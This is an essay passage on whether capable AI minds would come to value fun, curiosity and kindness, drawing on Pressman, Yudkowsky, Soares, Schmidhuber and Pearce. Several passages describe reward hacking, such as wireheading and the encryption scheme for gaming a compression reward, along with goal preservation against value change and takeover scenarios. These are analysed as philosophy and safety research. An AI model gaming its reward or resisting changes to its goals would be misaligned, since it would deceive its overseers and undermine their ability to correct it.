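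Moorhouse and MacAskill also question the popular view that humans would agree with one another after reflection but not with aliens or machines. If shared human preferences are too vague to lead different people to the same detailed values, then people would agree only if something about the world led them there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. That could influence other minds as well. They therefore think it more likely that convergence either extends well beyond humans or fails even among us.

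They see more hope in a minority, even one person in a million, who come to the right view and bargain with everyone else. If most people cared little about the welfare of minds that run on computers, but could improve it cheaply, those who did care could pay the rest to improve it. But people who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants.

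## Would any capable mind enjoy anything?

According to the convergence argument, minds would come to value enjoyment as well as kindness. Even if reasoning can't make every mind want the same things, minds may need enjoyment to learn well. Humans learn a great deal because they are curious, play, and get bored with what they already know. A mind that did none of this might be too bad at learning to become very capable, so perhaps every highly capable mind has fun.

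A reward signal, a drive and enjoyment are easy to confuse in this argument. Suppose engineers train a robot to map buildings by giving it a point for each new room it enters. The points are a reward signal, which the training process uses to make the robot more likely to repeat what it has just done. When training ends, the engineers switch off the points, but the robot still heads for rooms it hasn't seen. It now has a drive, a standing tendency to seek something out. The robot enjoys exploring only if entering a new room feels good to it, and we still don't know whether it does.

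Drive and enjoyment can occur separately in people. A man who keeps reading bad news on his phone at two in the morning has a strong drive to continue, but he may enjoy none of it. A woman whose friends drag her to a concert may love it even though she never wanted to go. Programmers also use words for feelings to describe things that needn't be feelings. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) present an algorithm in which "boredom" and "curiosity" are mathematical quantities that together make a learner explore well, which could happen without anything feeling bored.

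### When is it worth trying something new?

A learner with limited time has to choose between exploring (trying options it knows little about) and exploiting (using the best option it has found). Suppose a fisherman catches 5 fish a day at a spot he knows. Another bay has a 20 per cent chance of yielding 10 fish every day and an 80 per cent chance of yielding none, and he can find out which by fishing there for one day.

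On average he would catch 2 fish on that first day, so the trial costs him 3. But there is a 20 per cent chance that he will then catch 5 extra fish on each remaining day, which is worth an average of 1 fish a day. If *n* days of the season remain, including the day of the trial, his expected gain from trying the bay is

(*n* − 1) − 3 = *n* − 4.

With two days left, he should stay where he is. With four days left it makes no difference, and with a hundred days left the trial is worth 96 fish. This may be one reason children are more curious than old people, who have less time to use what they discover.

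Any mind in the fisherman's position does better if it sometimes explores. But after one day he knows which spot is better and should fish there for the rest of the season. He has reason to explore again only if something changes, for example if the fish move when the water warms.

Animals may use feelings to make this choice. According to *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, seeking information matters so much for learning that animals may have come to value it even without an immediate reward. Activities that yield no information may also have become unpleasant, which would explain boredom. If so, we evolved to like novelty because it was useful, and we now want it even when it isn't.

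### Pressman's estimate

In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), Pressman extends this kind of reasoning to machines that might succeed us. He divides fun into several traits and argues that machines would need most of them to work at all.

Pressman starts with boredom. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so once it has repeated a word, it becomes more likely to repeat it again and can get stuck in a loop. An agent built on such a model needs a way to break out of these loops. Pressman suspects that human boredom does this over many timescales, or makes us explore more when we have stopped learning. He gives a 90 per cent chance that our successors would get bored in a way we would recognise as valuable.

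He also gives a 90 per cent chance that they would keep choosing new things to learn, which he calls continual active learning. Humans do this, and so do some of the more successful experimental agents, such as Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft.

A mind that wants only high rewards could set its own reward record to the maximum, which is easier than having fun. Everitt and colleagues described a hedonistic chess-playing agent that does this. It is called wireheading, and Pressman accepts that a strong planner aiming directly at reward would do it. But an agent that cheats on the first steps of a long plan will fail at the later ones, so he thinks developers could train agents on tasks with checkable results until they learned not to cheat, much as most people who could get heroin avoid it because they have learned to fear it. Developers also meet the problem early, and may have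 to solve it before they can build reliable general agents. Pressman puts the chance that such agents wouldn't wirehead at 80 per cent.

Multiplying these three estimates gives a chance of about 65 per cent that our successors would want to have fun in his sense. He also gives an 80 per cent chance that they would be conscious, a 90 per cent chance that there would be more than one of them, and a 99 per cent chance that they would care about each other if they wanted to have fun. The product of all six numbers is about 46 per cent, which he lowers to about a third because his list leaves things out. He also gives a chance of about 50 per cent that they would feel they had a will of their own, but doesn't include it in the calculation.

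His figure of 99 per cent seems much too high. It rests on his view that minds that want fun will want to have it together, but his main examples of things people do purely for fun are video games, which he describes as solitary. A mind could also play against opponents that feel nothing, or force others to keep playing.

Pressman also multiplies the chances that each trait is *missing*, and gets a chance of about 4 in 10 million that the future keeps nothing of value. He thinks this is a little extreme and advises readers to take his numbers "seriously but not literally". He put the chance that the minds wouldn't care about each other at 1 per cent, but he was assuming that they wanted to have fun. If they didn't, that chance might be 90 per cent, which would raise the result to about 1 in 28,000. The result would rise further if one mistake in a machine's design could remove several of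 the traits at once.

His calculation also has no separate step for enjoyment. A conscious mind could get bored, keep learning and leave its reward record alone without enjoying any of it, like a student who revises hard for an exam in a subject she hates. If a mind with the other traits had an even chance of enjoying what it does, the 46 per cent would fall to 23 per cent.

### Exploring without liking it

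Yudkowsky values boredom as highly as Pressman does. His 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most harm the future. By boredom he means wanting to keep having experiences that teach us something new. We want to get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the pixels change colour slightly each time, but not with breathing.

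He denies that every mind which needs to explore will share this preference. A paperclip maximiser would begin by doing a lot of research into better ways of making paperclips. As useful discoveries became rarer, it would do less research and make more paperclips, repeating the best method it knew at each stage. He also imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, while machines that feel nothing search for a better one. The aliens presumably enjoy themselves a great deal, so they are a counterexample to a universal love of novelty but not to universal enjoyment.

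A reader of the essay doubted that even humans want as much novelty as Yudkowsky thinks. Many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and some still have fun after playing Mario Kart thousands of times. Perhaps these people are learning small things that an observer would miss. But if humans differ this much about what is boring, it is hard to be confident that very different minds would agree.

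Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the If Anyone Builds It supplement. In their example, a curious person might dig in an odd-looking patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure. A mind could also decide by calculation when to dig. It could notice that information with no obvious use has sometimes turned out to be valuable, and work out which kinds of surprise tend to be worth investigating. It might then decide to investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but to check discoloured soil only when that takes little effort.

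Estimating the value of information directly might work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor was throwing lightning bolts. The mathematics of how lightning really works often bores students, though it is far more useful than stories about Thor. A mind that estimated the value of information directly wouldn't need to find the useful explanation exciting.

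In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares distinguishes behaving as curious people do from having a drive that produces the behaviour, and distinguishes both from valuing curiosity for its own sake. An argument that a mind must investigate surprises supports only the claim that it will behave as curious people do.

One commenter on Soares's post applied the same point to play. A kitten has to practise pouncing because its mother can't copy her skills into its brain. A robot cat could start with everything earlier robot cats had learned, and would need only a few seconds to adjust to its new body. Exploration might not require curious individuals either. Each robot in a group could be given a different theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, while a central system learned from the results. The group would explore very well without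 any robot questioning its own theory.

Another commenter asked how a mind would become intelligent enough to plan all this. A drive to investigate can give a learner useful feedback long before the learner can calculate what information is worth. I think this is the best argument for expecting curiosity in capable minds. People who can estimate the value of an experiment usually spent their childhoods exploring things without a particular purpose, and machines may need a similar period.

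But a drive that helped a mind become capable might not last. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI could acquire such drives in training, and say pure calculation is only the most likely outcome. A mind that didn't value its curiosity for its own sake might still replace it later with a calculation, as they argue about reflection in general. To such a mind, an offer to make it feel curious might seem as strange as a drug that made you feel delighted whenever you opened a car door. You already open car doors when you need to, and the drug might make you waste time opening and closing them.

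### Schmidhuber's compression drive

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked out an unusually precise version of the idea that capable minds need curiosity. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposes that a mind should store everything it observes and keep looking for shorter ways to describe it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved:

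reward ∝ *L*(before) − *L*(after),

where *L* is the length of the shortest description it has found of everything it has observed.

Suppose a mind needs 10,000 bits to store a long list of tide heights. It then notices that the tides follow the Moon. A 500-bit rule predicts most of the heights, and another 2,000 bits record its small errors. The mind has saved 7,500 bits and receives a reward of that size. Once it has learned everything it can about the tides, it gets no more reward from them and turns to something else.

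A mind with this drive would be bored in a dark room, where it can already predict everything. It would also be bored by a screen of random static, because it can never learn to predict what comes next. With simpler kinds of artificial curiosity, such as a reward for every wrong prediction, a machine may watch the static forever. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

Schmidhuber argues that designers should build in curiosity. A perfect learner with unlimited time would discover for itself when curiosity was useful, but a real one may work for years without an external reward to guide it. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help a mind achieve its other goals, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm it.

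Recent work also suggests that minds can have good reason to lose interest in things. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat something as interesting to the extent that a mind can expect to compress it further. They proved that, under their assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and tests on three simple kinds of computer program supported this. If the chance halved with every fruitless hour, after ten hours it would be about a thousandth of what it was. It would be reasonable for a mind to give up on a puzzle by then, whether or not it felt bored.

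Schmidhuber makes much larger claims for the drive, including that it explains essential aspects of art, music and jokes. He presented these ideas in 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A reporter who heard the talk for The New Atlantis (2009) found it thought-provoking but wrote that Schmidhuber had mistaken a useful metaphor for the essence of intelligence. The reporter argued that simple equations might underlie one of Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, but people find the painting beautiful, not the equations.

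By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber also proposed in the talk that gains in compression would be the best and most moral goal for an AI, because they would lead it to do science and make art. In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead do something like build a device that encrypted a long string of zeros with a random secret key and later revealed the key.

Encryption would make a million zeros look like a million random bits, and the AI would have to store them all. When it received the key, which might be only 256 bits long, it could replace the string with the key and a short instruction. This would save more than 999,000 bits, over a hundred times as many as it saved by understanding the tides. Then the device could choose a new key and start again. The AI would know in advance that the string was all zeros, but with limited computing power it couldn't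 guess the key, so every round would bring another large saving. It could keep earning rewards this way without learning anything about the world.

A designer could try to rule this out by rewarding the AI only when its general methods of compression improve. After a few rounds the AI would know what to do with a key, so further keys would earn it nothing. But it might find other private puzzles, such as the endlessly complicated patterns that some very simple programs produce. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) points out more generally that some things interesting by Schmidhuber's definition don't interest humans. Looks adds that humans often prefer pleasures that don't satisfy them too soon, even when something else would teach them more.

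Yudkowsky's example is a strong objection to making compression an AI's only goal. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that capable minds will have *some* drive to understand things, because other goals could limit that drive, just as people who enjoy puzzles still stop to eat.

Minds with the same drive may also be interested in different things. Something can be compressible to one mind and already familiar, or hopelessly confusing, to another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber write that general intelligences might eventually share a sense of what is interesting, but they don't assume this. They point out that humans and present AI systems learn in very different ways and already know different things, so what helps one learn may not help the other.

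### Is any of it felt?

Even if the practical argument succeeds and every capable mind seeks out novelty whenever it is useful, such minds might not enjoy anything. Whether they would depends on what makes an experience conscious, and on whether their experiences would be pleasant.

Schmidhuber thinks consciousness follows from compression too. A mind is present in everything it does and observes, so it can shorten its records by forming an internal symbol for itself. When that symbol is active, he says, we could call the mind conscious. This plausibly explains why a mind would represent itself, but a mind could do that without feeling anything. Pressman makes a similar distinction in his view of language models, which he thinks are clearly self-aware in some sense, though he leaves open whether they experience anything. He expects machines that rely more on searching through possible plans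 to be less conscious.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that intelligence needs pleasure and pain. They suggest that pain began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, perhaps without involving a brain. Evolution later added a general signal for "don't do that again", and then the ability to predict which actions would trigger that signal. A mind with a different history could revise its predictions after a failure and choose a better plan without feeling pain. The best chess programs already play better than humans without being happy when they win.

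Philosophers who think that feelings consist in what mental states *do* may be more hopeful. If pleasure is just a state that makes a mind seek more of something and learn from getting it, many minds with drives would feel it. But a planner that explored only because it calculated that exploring was best might have no such state. And if pleasure depends on something particular to living brains, a machine could have every useful drive and enjoy nothing.

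Even a mind that could enjoy things might not value enjoyment. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument for goal preservation to happiness. A machine that wanted only to make titanium cubes would decline to become a mind that pursued happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. It would decline even if it correctly predicted that, once changed, it would never want to change back.

A mind that already cares how it feels may still not care about novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why such a mind would make its good feelings depend on discovering things when it could feel good all the time. Pressman counts wireheading as a failure to have fun. Whatever we might think of a future full of wireheaded minds, one that felt intense pleasure would still value enjoyment as the convergence argument defines it, though it might value only its own enjoyment.

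## Would knowing how joy and pain feel make a mind care about everyone's?

A mind that enjoys its own life could still be indifferent to everyone else's. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks this indifference is a kind of ignorance. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he argues that a mind that fully understood what other beings feel could not wantonly hurt them. If he is right, minds that explored every kind of experience would become kind because of what they learned.

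### Pearce's argument

Pearce starts from hedonic tone, the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. He doesn't set his argument out as a list, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Hedonic tone is a real feature of the world.
2. A mind that has never felt it therefore lacks some knowledge of the world.
3. To feel agony is to find it bad.
4. Agony is no less bad when somebody else feels it.
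5. So a mind that fully grasped every point of view would not wantonly cause agony.

Pearce uses the example of bats to explain what an unfeeling mind would lack. You could learn everything about how a bat's sonar works and still not know what it is like to find your way around a cave with it. Similarly, a machine might know exactly which nerves fire when a woman burns her hand without knowing how the burn feels.

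In forum posts collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce defends the claim that agony is bad in itself. He imagines scientists using electrodes and conditioning to make a man love paperclips above everything else. The man's love depends on connections between the parts of his brain that represent paperclips and the parts that produce pleasure. If someone cut those connections, he would stop caring about paperclips, and if he learned some neuroscience, he would realise that paperclips had never been valuable in themselves. Pearce thinks agony is different because its badness is part of how it feels and doesn't depend on a connection to anything else.

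Pearce thinks we discount other people's agony because of an "egocentric illusion". Each of us seems to be at the centre of the world, and our own child seems to matter more than a distant country. Evolution gave us this outlook because it helped our ancestors spread their genes, but Pearce thinks it is as mistaken as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He imagines a slave-owner called Jill, who can't directly feel how badly her slaves want to be free. She also can't directly feel how badly she will want money when she is old, but it would be foolish to empty her savings account for that reason.

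Pearce's model for a mind without this illusion is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. In 2007 Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward touched the faces of volunteers who were watching someone else's face being touched, and asked them to report only the touch on their own skin. The ten who had the condition were more likely than the others to report a touch they had only seen. They also scored higher on the part of an empathy questionnaire that measures emotional reactions to other people, but not on the parts that measure social skill and working out what others think. In 2009 Banissy and colleagues screened 567 students and estimated that about 1.6 per cent of people have the condition.

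These results give Pearce some support, since the people who shared others' sensations also reported stronger feelings for them. But that group had only ten people, and Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues found no heightened empathy in a larger one they tested in 2016. Feeling a tap on your cheek when you see someone else's cheek tapped is also very different from feeling their grief. Pearce's claim that the condition makes deliberate unfriendliness "in effect, biologically impossible" goes far beyond what these experiments could establish.

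### Do we learn that pain is bad by feeling it?

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a view close to Pearce's in her 2016 book *The Feeling of Value*. In a summary of the book, *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), she imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. The scientist writes down colours, sounds and smells, but is left with two qualities that can only be described accurately by calling one good and the other bad. Rawlette concludes that our idea of something being good or bad in itself comes from experiencing these two qualities. If we had never felt pleasure or pain, we might still pursue some things and avoid others, but we wouldn't know what it was for anything to be worth pursuing.

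Her view implies that a torturer's pleasure is good in itself. She accepts this, but adds that a disposition to enjoy torture is one of the worst traits a person can have, because of what it leads to.

Other philosophers think pain is bad only because of our attitude to it. Christine Korsgaard points out that pain is less horrible if you lie down and stop fighting it, although the sensation is the same. Some patients on morphine, or who have had certain kinds of brain surgery, even feel a pain and don't mind it. Rawlette thinks these patients still have the bodily sensation but have lost a second part of the experience, a feeling of badness. Her opponents think the patients have instead lost the disposition to avoid the sensation.

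Rawlette replies that the badness of pain can't just be avoidance, because people sometimes pull away from harm by reflex without feeling pain. It can't be a plan to avoid something either, because newborns feel pain and can't make plans. These are good objections to the simplest versions of the rival view. But someone could still say that pain is bad because the creature feeling it wants it to stop, and a newborn can surely want that.

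The morphine cases also weaken Pearce's contrast between agony and the love of paperclips, because one drug can remove the badness of a pain just as another can remove the appeal of paperclips. Pearce could reasonably answer that a pain you don't mind is no longer agony, but then a mind could receive all the bodily sensations of an injured person and still not feel what Pearce thinks it needs to feel.

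In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu argues that we can gain moral knowledge through introspection, or looking inward at what an experience is like. Introspection is a reliable way to learn that one sound seems louder than another, and he thinks it is also a reliable way to learn that pleasure is good. Because he considers no other source of moral belief reliable on its own, he concludes that pleasure is the only good thing. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), he adds that an experience can be "subjective", in the sense of being in a mind, while the facts about it are objective.

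Joe Carlsmith rejects this kind of argument in his 2022 essay *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. Defenders of the argument compare the goodness of pleasure to the redness of a red experience, which you seem to encounter directly and can't be wrong about. Carlsmith objects that many philosophers who believe in objective value think it is something beyond the natural world. On their view, experiencing pleasure directly wouldn't acquaint you with its value. You would know how pleasure felt but still have to find out whether it was valuable.

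Sinhababu could avoid the objection by saying that goodness is only a felt quality. The knowledge would then be easier to acquire, but it would be less clear why another mind should act on it. Another of his arguments has the same difficulty. He proposes that something is good if and only if it *should* please every possible being that perceives moral value, and argues that only pleasure meets this test. A mind that took no pleasure in anyone's happiness would then be making a mistake, like a colour-blind man who says two different apples look the same. But like him, it might never correct the mistake.

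### From "bad for me" to "bad, whoever has it"

Even if feeling agony teaches a mind that its own agony is bad, the mind still needs a reason to conclude that everyone's is. Thomas Nagel gives a well-known defence of this conclusion in his lectures *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979). He imagines two people in pain in neighbouring beds and asks why one should want the other to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question "crazy" because he thinks it is obvious that pain is awful and that the other person's is "just as awful as yours".

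In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argues that severe pain strikes you as bad without your first having to notice that it is yours. So he thinks that when you consider the pain impartially, you should judge that "this experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it".

In *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value* (1990), George Carlson replies that Nagel needs to show that the awfulness of pain is itself agent-neutral, and that he doesn't. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for everyone, while an agent-relative one is a reason only for a particular person, such as the one in pain. Two pains can be equally awful even if each gives a reason only to the person who has it.

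A little arithmetic makes the gap clearer. Let *h*ᵢ be how good or bad person *i* feels, and let *w*ᵢ be how much a mind cares about that person. A mind that cares only about feelings might try to make

Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

as large as possible, where the sum covers everyone it could affect. Suppose your pain is at −3, the other man's is at −8, and there is one dose of a drug that would bring either pain to zero. If you care about both of you equally, giving him the drug is worth 8 and keeping it is worth 3, so you give it to him. If you care about him a fifth as much as about yourself, giving it to him is worth only 1.6, and you keep it.

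With perfect empathy, you would know that the two pains are −3 and −8, but the generous and selfish versions of you both know that already. Nagel may be right that the selfish version ignores a good reason, but that is a claim about how much weight each pain should get, and nobody can work out the weights from the pains alone.

Rawlette offers three arguments for setting them equal. She reports that when she is in pain, it feels as though anyone who can stop it ought to, not just her. She also points out that we feel pleasure and pain long before we have any idea of ourselves as agents, so these feelings can't contain the thought that only one person should act on them.

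But a feeling that doesn't refer to anyone in particular needn't be impartial. A thirsty dog probably doesn't think of itself as one dog among many, so its thirst doesn't include the idea that the water is for *this* dog, yet it may still drink the whole bowl and leave none for other dogs. Similarly, a mind might find its own pain bad without thinking of it as "mine", and not respond to pains it doesn't feel.

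Her remaining argument comes from the philosophy of personal identity. If a person is only a chain of connected experiences, beliefs and desires, you have no deep connection to your future self that you don't also have to other people. So if your future pain gives you a reason to act, theirs should too. Like Parfit's similar argument, this can influence only minds that already care about their own future. Such a mind might also draw the opposite conclusion and stop caring about its own future pain, rather than start caring about other people's.

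Pearce's Jill faces the same choice. She can feel neither her own future poverty nor her slaves' present misery, so it would be inconsistent to save for her old age but dismiss their misery because she can't feel it. But she might say that she saves because the old woman will be her. Pearce calls this an illusion. Believing that you are the centre of the universe is an illusion, but Jill can care most about herself without believing that. Similarly, people who love their own children most don't usually think those children are objectively more important than other children.

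### Can a mind understand suffering without being moved?

Philosophers often use Frank Jackson's story of Mary to discuss what an unfeeling mind would lack. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, but seems to learn something when she first sees a red tomato. David Lewis thought she gains no new fact, only new abilities, such as imagining red. If the same is true of pain, a mind that had never felt any might know every fact about it and lack only the ability to imagine it.

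People born unable to feel pain come close to being Mary with respect to it. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve of them in 2006. The patients judged how much pain people were in from their faces about as well as other volunteers. But when they saw videos of injuries in which nobody's reaction was visible, they tended to underestimate the pain and were less upset. So people can recognise a pain they have never had, though having felt it seems to help them notice it and mind it. Unlike these patients, who had felt sadness and fear, a machine might have felt nothing.

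In 2013, Pearce argued about such a machine with readers of the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a guide co-written by a member called crazy88. The guide used a woman choosing a hamburger as an example of rational choice, and Pearce objected that she was ignoring a cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. When the discussion turned to the paperclip maximiser, Pearce wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". A reader answered that, by the same reasoning, anyone who doesn't want to make paperclips hasn't understood their appeal.

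Pearce replied that there is no evidence of any feeling that makes paperclips matter the way pleasure and pain do. In a later post on HedWeb, he still held that nothing could matter without hedonic tone. But Yudkowsky, who also took part in the discussion, said that the maximiser doesn't need to feel anything about paperclips to pursue them.

Suppose a machine has to predict a man who is being tortured. It must predict what he will say, what he would do to make the torture stop, and that he might later write that it is impossible to describe. Yudkowsky argued that if the machine gets all this right, nothing about the man will surprise it, and it has all the knowledge that makes a mind powerful. If it still doesn't know how torture feels, then by the same standard humans don't know what it is like to be a mind whose feelings drive it to make paperclips, and most of us don't consider that a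 reason to make paperclips.

Yudkowsky also had an explanation for why Pearce's view seems so natural. In a human brain, happiness comes with something like an instruction to seek more of it. When we imagine another mind really knowing what happiness is, we imagine it with the same instruction, so we picture it seeking more happiness too.

Pearce answered that wanting and liking can occur separately. Some drugs are said to produce bliss without desire, and it is possible to increase desire in a brain while blocking pleasure. This is a good objection to the idea that happiness is *nothing but* an instruction, but it also counts against Pearce. If a mind can be in bliss without wanting anything, then feeling how good bliss is doesn't guarantee that the mind will try to produce it, for itself or for others. Lewis once described a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his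 fingers, and who has no wish to be rid of it. If such a man is possible, then feeling pain doesn't guarantee that a mind will try to stop it, in itself or in others. Many philosophers would say that what he feels isn't really pain, but then they are including the wish to be rid of it in what they mean by "pain".

Commenters also discussed the possibility that the maximiser might predict the tortured man by simulating him in so much detail that the simulation suffers. One argued that the machine would then be suffering too, since part of it was. Another replied that this wouldn't change what the machine did unless that part controlled its actions. It could keep the simulation separate from its decisions, as with the monk's values in an earlier example, and go on making paperclips while some of the worst agony in the universe happened inside it.

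Pearce could fairly say that in this case only the simulated man understands the agony, and the part of the machine that makes plans doesn't. If the planning part were also consumed by unbearable agony, Pearce thinks the machine would stop what it was doing. It probably would, at least while the agony lasted, but so would a selfish person. For the argument to work, the machine must care about *other* beings' agony after its own has ended. An interrogator who has been waterboarded in training knows how it feels, and he might still do it to a prisoner.

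Psychopaths are the most familiar example of people who seem to understand suffering without being moved by it. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched videos of hands touching each other lovingly, painfully or in other emotional ways. The researchers identified which brain regions were active when the participants were touched in similar ways. At first, the videos activated these regions less in the psychopaths than in the others. But when the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos were feeling, most of the difference disappeared.

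The psychopaths therefore seem to have had much of the ability to share other people's feelings, but to have used it only when asked. This is some evidence against the idea that they are cruel because they can't represent what their victims feel. But brain activity is only indirect evidence of feeling, and briefly sharing the feeling of a slap on the hand isn't the same as fully grasping a victim's terror.

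Pearce accepts that a psychopath can know that his victims suffer and can often predict them better than they predict themselves. He replies that the psychopath doesn't feel their suffering as though it were his own, and that if he did, hurting them would be like hurting himself. That may well be true while the feeling lasts, but a psychopath who could turn his empathy on and off would have an obvious reason to leave it off.

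### The same circuit for self and others

A mind might have no such switch if it used the same machinery to understand itself and everyone else. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar suggestion on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He believes humans empathize with animals because we model others "with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he considers the most efficient way to do it.

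If an AI uses the same circuit to feel its own pain and to understand the pain of others, understanding others might be enough to make it care about them, even if it never reasons from its own pain to everyone's. Sharing a circuit is also efficient, so very different minds would have a reason to develop this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion. They trace human empathy to our ancestors' use of their own brains to predict one another. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that evolution later reused this mechanism to let our ancestors think about themselves, so humans may well have the shared circuit that Sutskever describes. But they think it was a shortcut that was easy only because our ancestors already had brains much like the ones they were trying to predict.

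An AI can't begin the same way. It has no toes or pain nerves, so it can't work out that stubbing a toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It also can't predict what people will find funny from what it finds funny itself. It has to learn about humans as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which does the same work as a human arm without blood.

The shortcut may still be efficient when an AI deals with other AIs of the same design. But this would make its empathy strongest for minds like its own, and humans would benefit only if they were similar enough. Sutskever's suggestion is more plausible for an AI that learns from human writing than for one that learns only from physics, because a system that learns to continue people's sentences has to represent their fears and wishes in some form. But the system may not have similar fears and wishes itself, or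 represent itself in the same terms.

Even if a mind used the same circuit to feel its own joy and pain and to imagine other people's, that wouldn't be enough to make it care about theirs. In his 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky distinguishes sympathy, which means being glad when others are glad and sorry when they are sorry, from predicting people by putting your own brain into a state similar to theirs. A chess player may imagine being her opponent, feel his alarm when his queen is attacked, and still be delighted to take it. We use the same imagination to comfort a friend and to surprise an enemy, so something else must determine what we use it for.

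Rawlette describes a case in which shared pain had the wrong effect. Leprosy can destroy feeling in the hands and feet, and patients injure themselves without noticing. The surgeon Paul Brand and his colleagues made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned patients when they were injuring themselves. The patients understood the warnings but often carried on with what they were doing. The team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off.

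Rawlette uses the case to argue that a useful warning has to hurt. But it also shows that people may act to stop their pain while ignoring the distant damage that causes it. A mind that felt everyone's suffering could relieve its own distress by helping the sufferers, but it could also look away, numb itself, or end the signal for good by getting rid of them. Kindness requires caring about the other person's pain, not only about your own experience of it.

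Sutskever has several reservations about his idea. When Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so humans would be a tiny part of what such an AI cared about, Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best aim. He would also like some limit on how powerful the strongest systems become, because people might not like the results if a very powerful system pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly. And while he is sure that evolution made humans care reliably about social matters such as being in good standing with others, he knows of no good explanation of how it did so. If even these feelings needed special wiring, concern for others may also need more than efficient modelling.

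### Is Pearce making a prediction or giving a definition?

Pearce's general reply to examples of clever minds that don't care is that a mind ignorant of pleasure and pain is ignorant of a fundamental feature of the world, and so isn't superintelligent in any sense he recognises. His claim that understanding leads to kindness is about what he calls *full-spectrum* superintelligence.

His six provisional criteria for intelligence include the logical and mathematical skill that IQ tests measure, but also the ability to take other minds' perspectives, to reason in every possible state of consciousness, and to tell what is important from what is trivial. He writes that intelligence "entails understanding what does—and doesn't—matter". If suffering is one of the things that matter, a mind that doesn't see this doesn't meet that last criterion, however well it plans.

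Pearce also has a demanding standard for understanding a feeling. He says that if you enjoy watching somebody panic, you have misrepresented the panic, because your own pleasure has distorted your idea of it. This gives him an answer to Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who on his account doesn't really know how much pain his victims are in. But we don't usually think a representation has to share the qualities of what it represents. A surgeon who stays calm while her patient screams may understand his pain better than his brother, who faints.

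The blog Qualia Computing reprinted part of Pearce's chapter as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* In 2019, G Gordon Worley III commented there that the argument assumes a superintelligence would model others with the same machinery it uses to model itself, and that otherwise there is no reason to expect empathy. A commenter called algekalipso replied that a mind isn't full-spectrum unless it can understand every subjective point of view, but granted that an unfeeling AI could still "take over the world".

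Pearce's conclusion is partly true by definition. If a mind counts as full-spectrum only when it feels everyone's pain as its own and gives each pain its proper weight, then no full-spectrum mind is cruel. It doesn't follow that every capable mind will be full-spectrum. Pearce accepts that a narrower superintelligence might turn cows and people into paperclips without understanding what it was doing. He also grants that a paperclip maximiser might have no wish to learn about feelings, just as an addict may care only about the next dose.

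Pearce does, however, predict that unfeeling machines will be bad at dealing with people, because working out what a person will do from physics alone would take longer than the age of the universe, and a machine that has never felt anything may have no better method. He could be wrong, since a machine might learn to predict people from their words and behaviour without feeling what they feel. He thought it safest to stay agnostic about whether machines would ever match human mind-reading in most situations.

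Pearce also predicts that the most intelligent minds of the future will be our descendants, who will have rewritten their genes and kept the capacity for pleasure and pain. His argument is much stronger for them. They would start with feelings that move them, some sympathy for others, and a human tendency to feel ashamed of caring only about themselves. If they could share one another's experiences directly, many might well become kinder. But Pearce warns that most people today would find reading each other's minds traumatic, because so many of our thoughts are ill-natured, and he expects most relationships would end bitterly.

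Even a kind mind might not keep humans as they are. Pearce doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" on Earth, and he thinks it might rebuild each of us as a "blissful smart angel".

In the LessWrong discussions, he separated his prediction about descendants with feelings from the case of the paperclip maximiser. He said he still struggled with the idea of a superintelligent maximiser, but that if one is possible, the orthogonality thesis is most likely true. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore largely about whether minds that feel nothing can become powerful, and whether they or our descendants will do so first.

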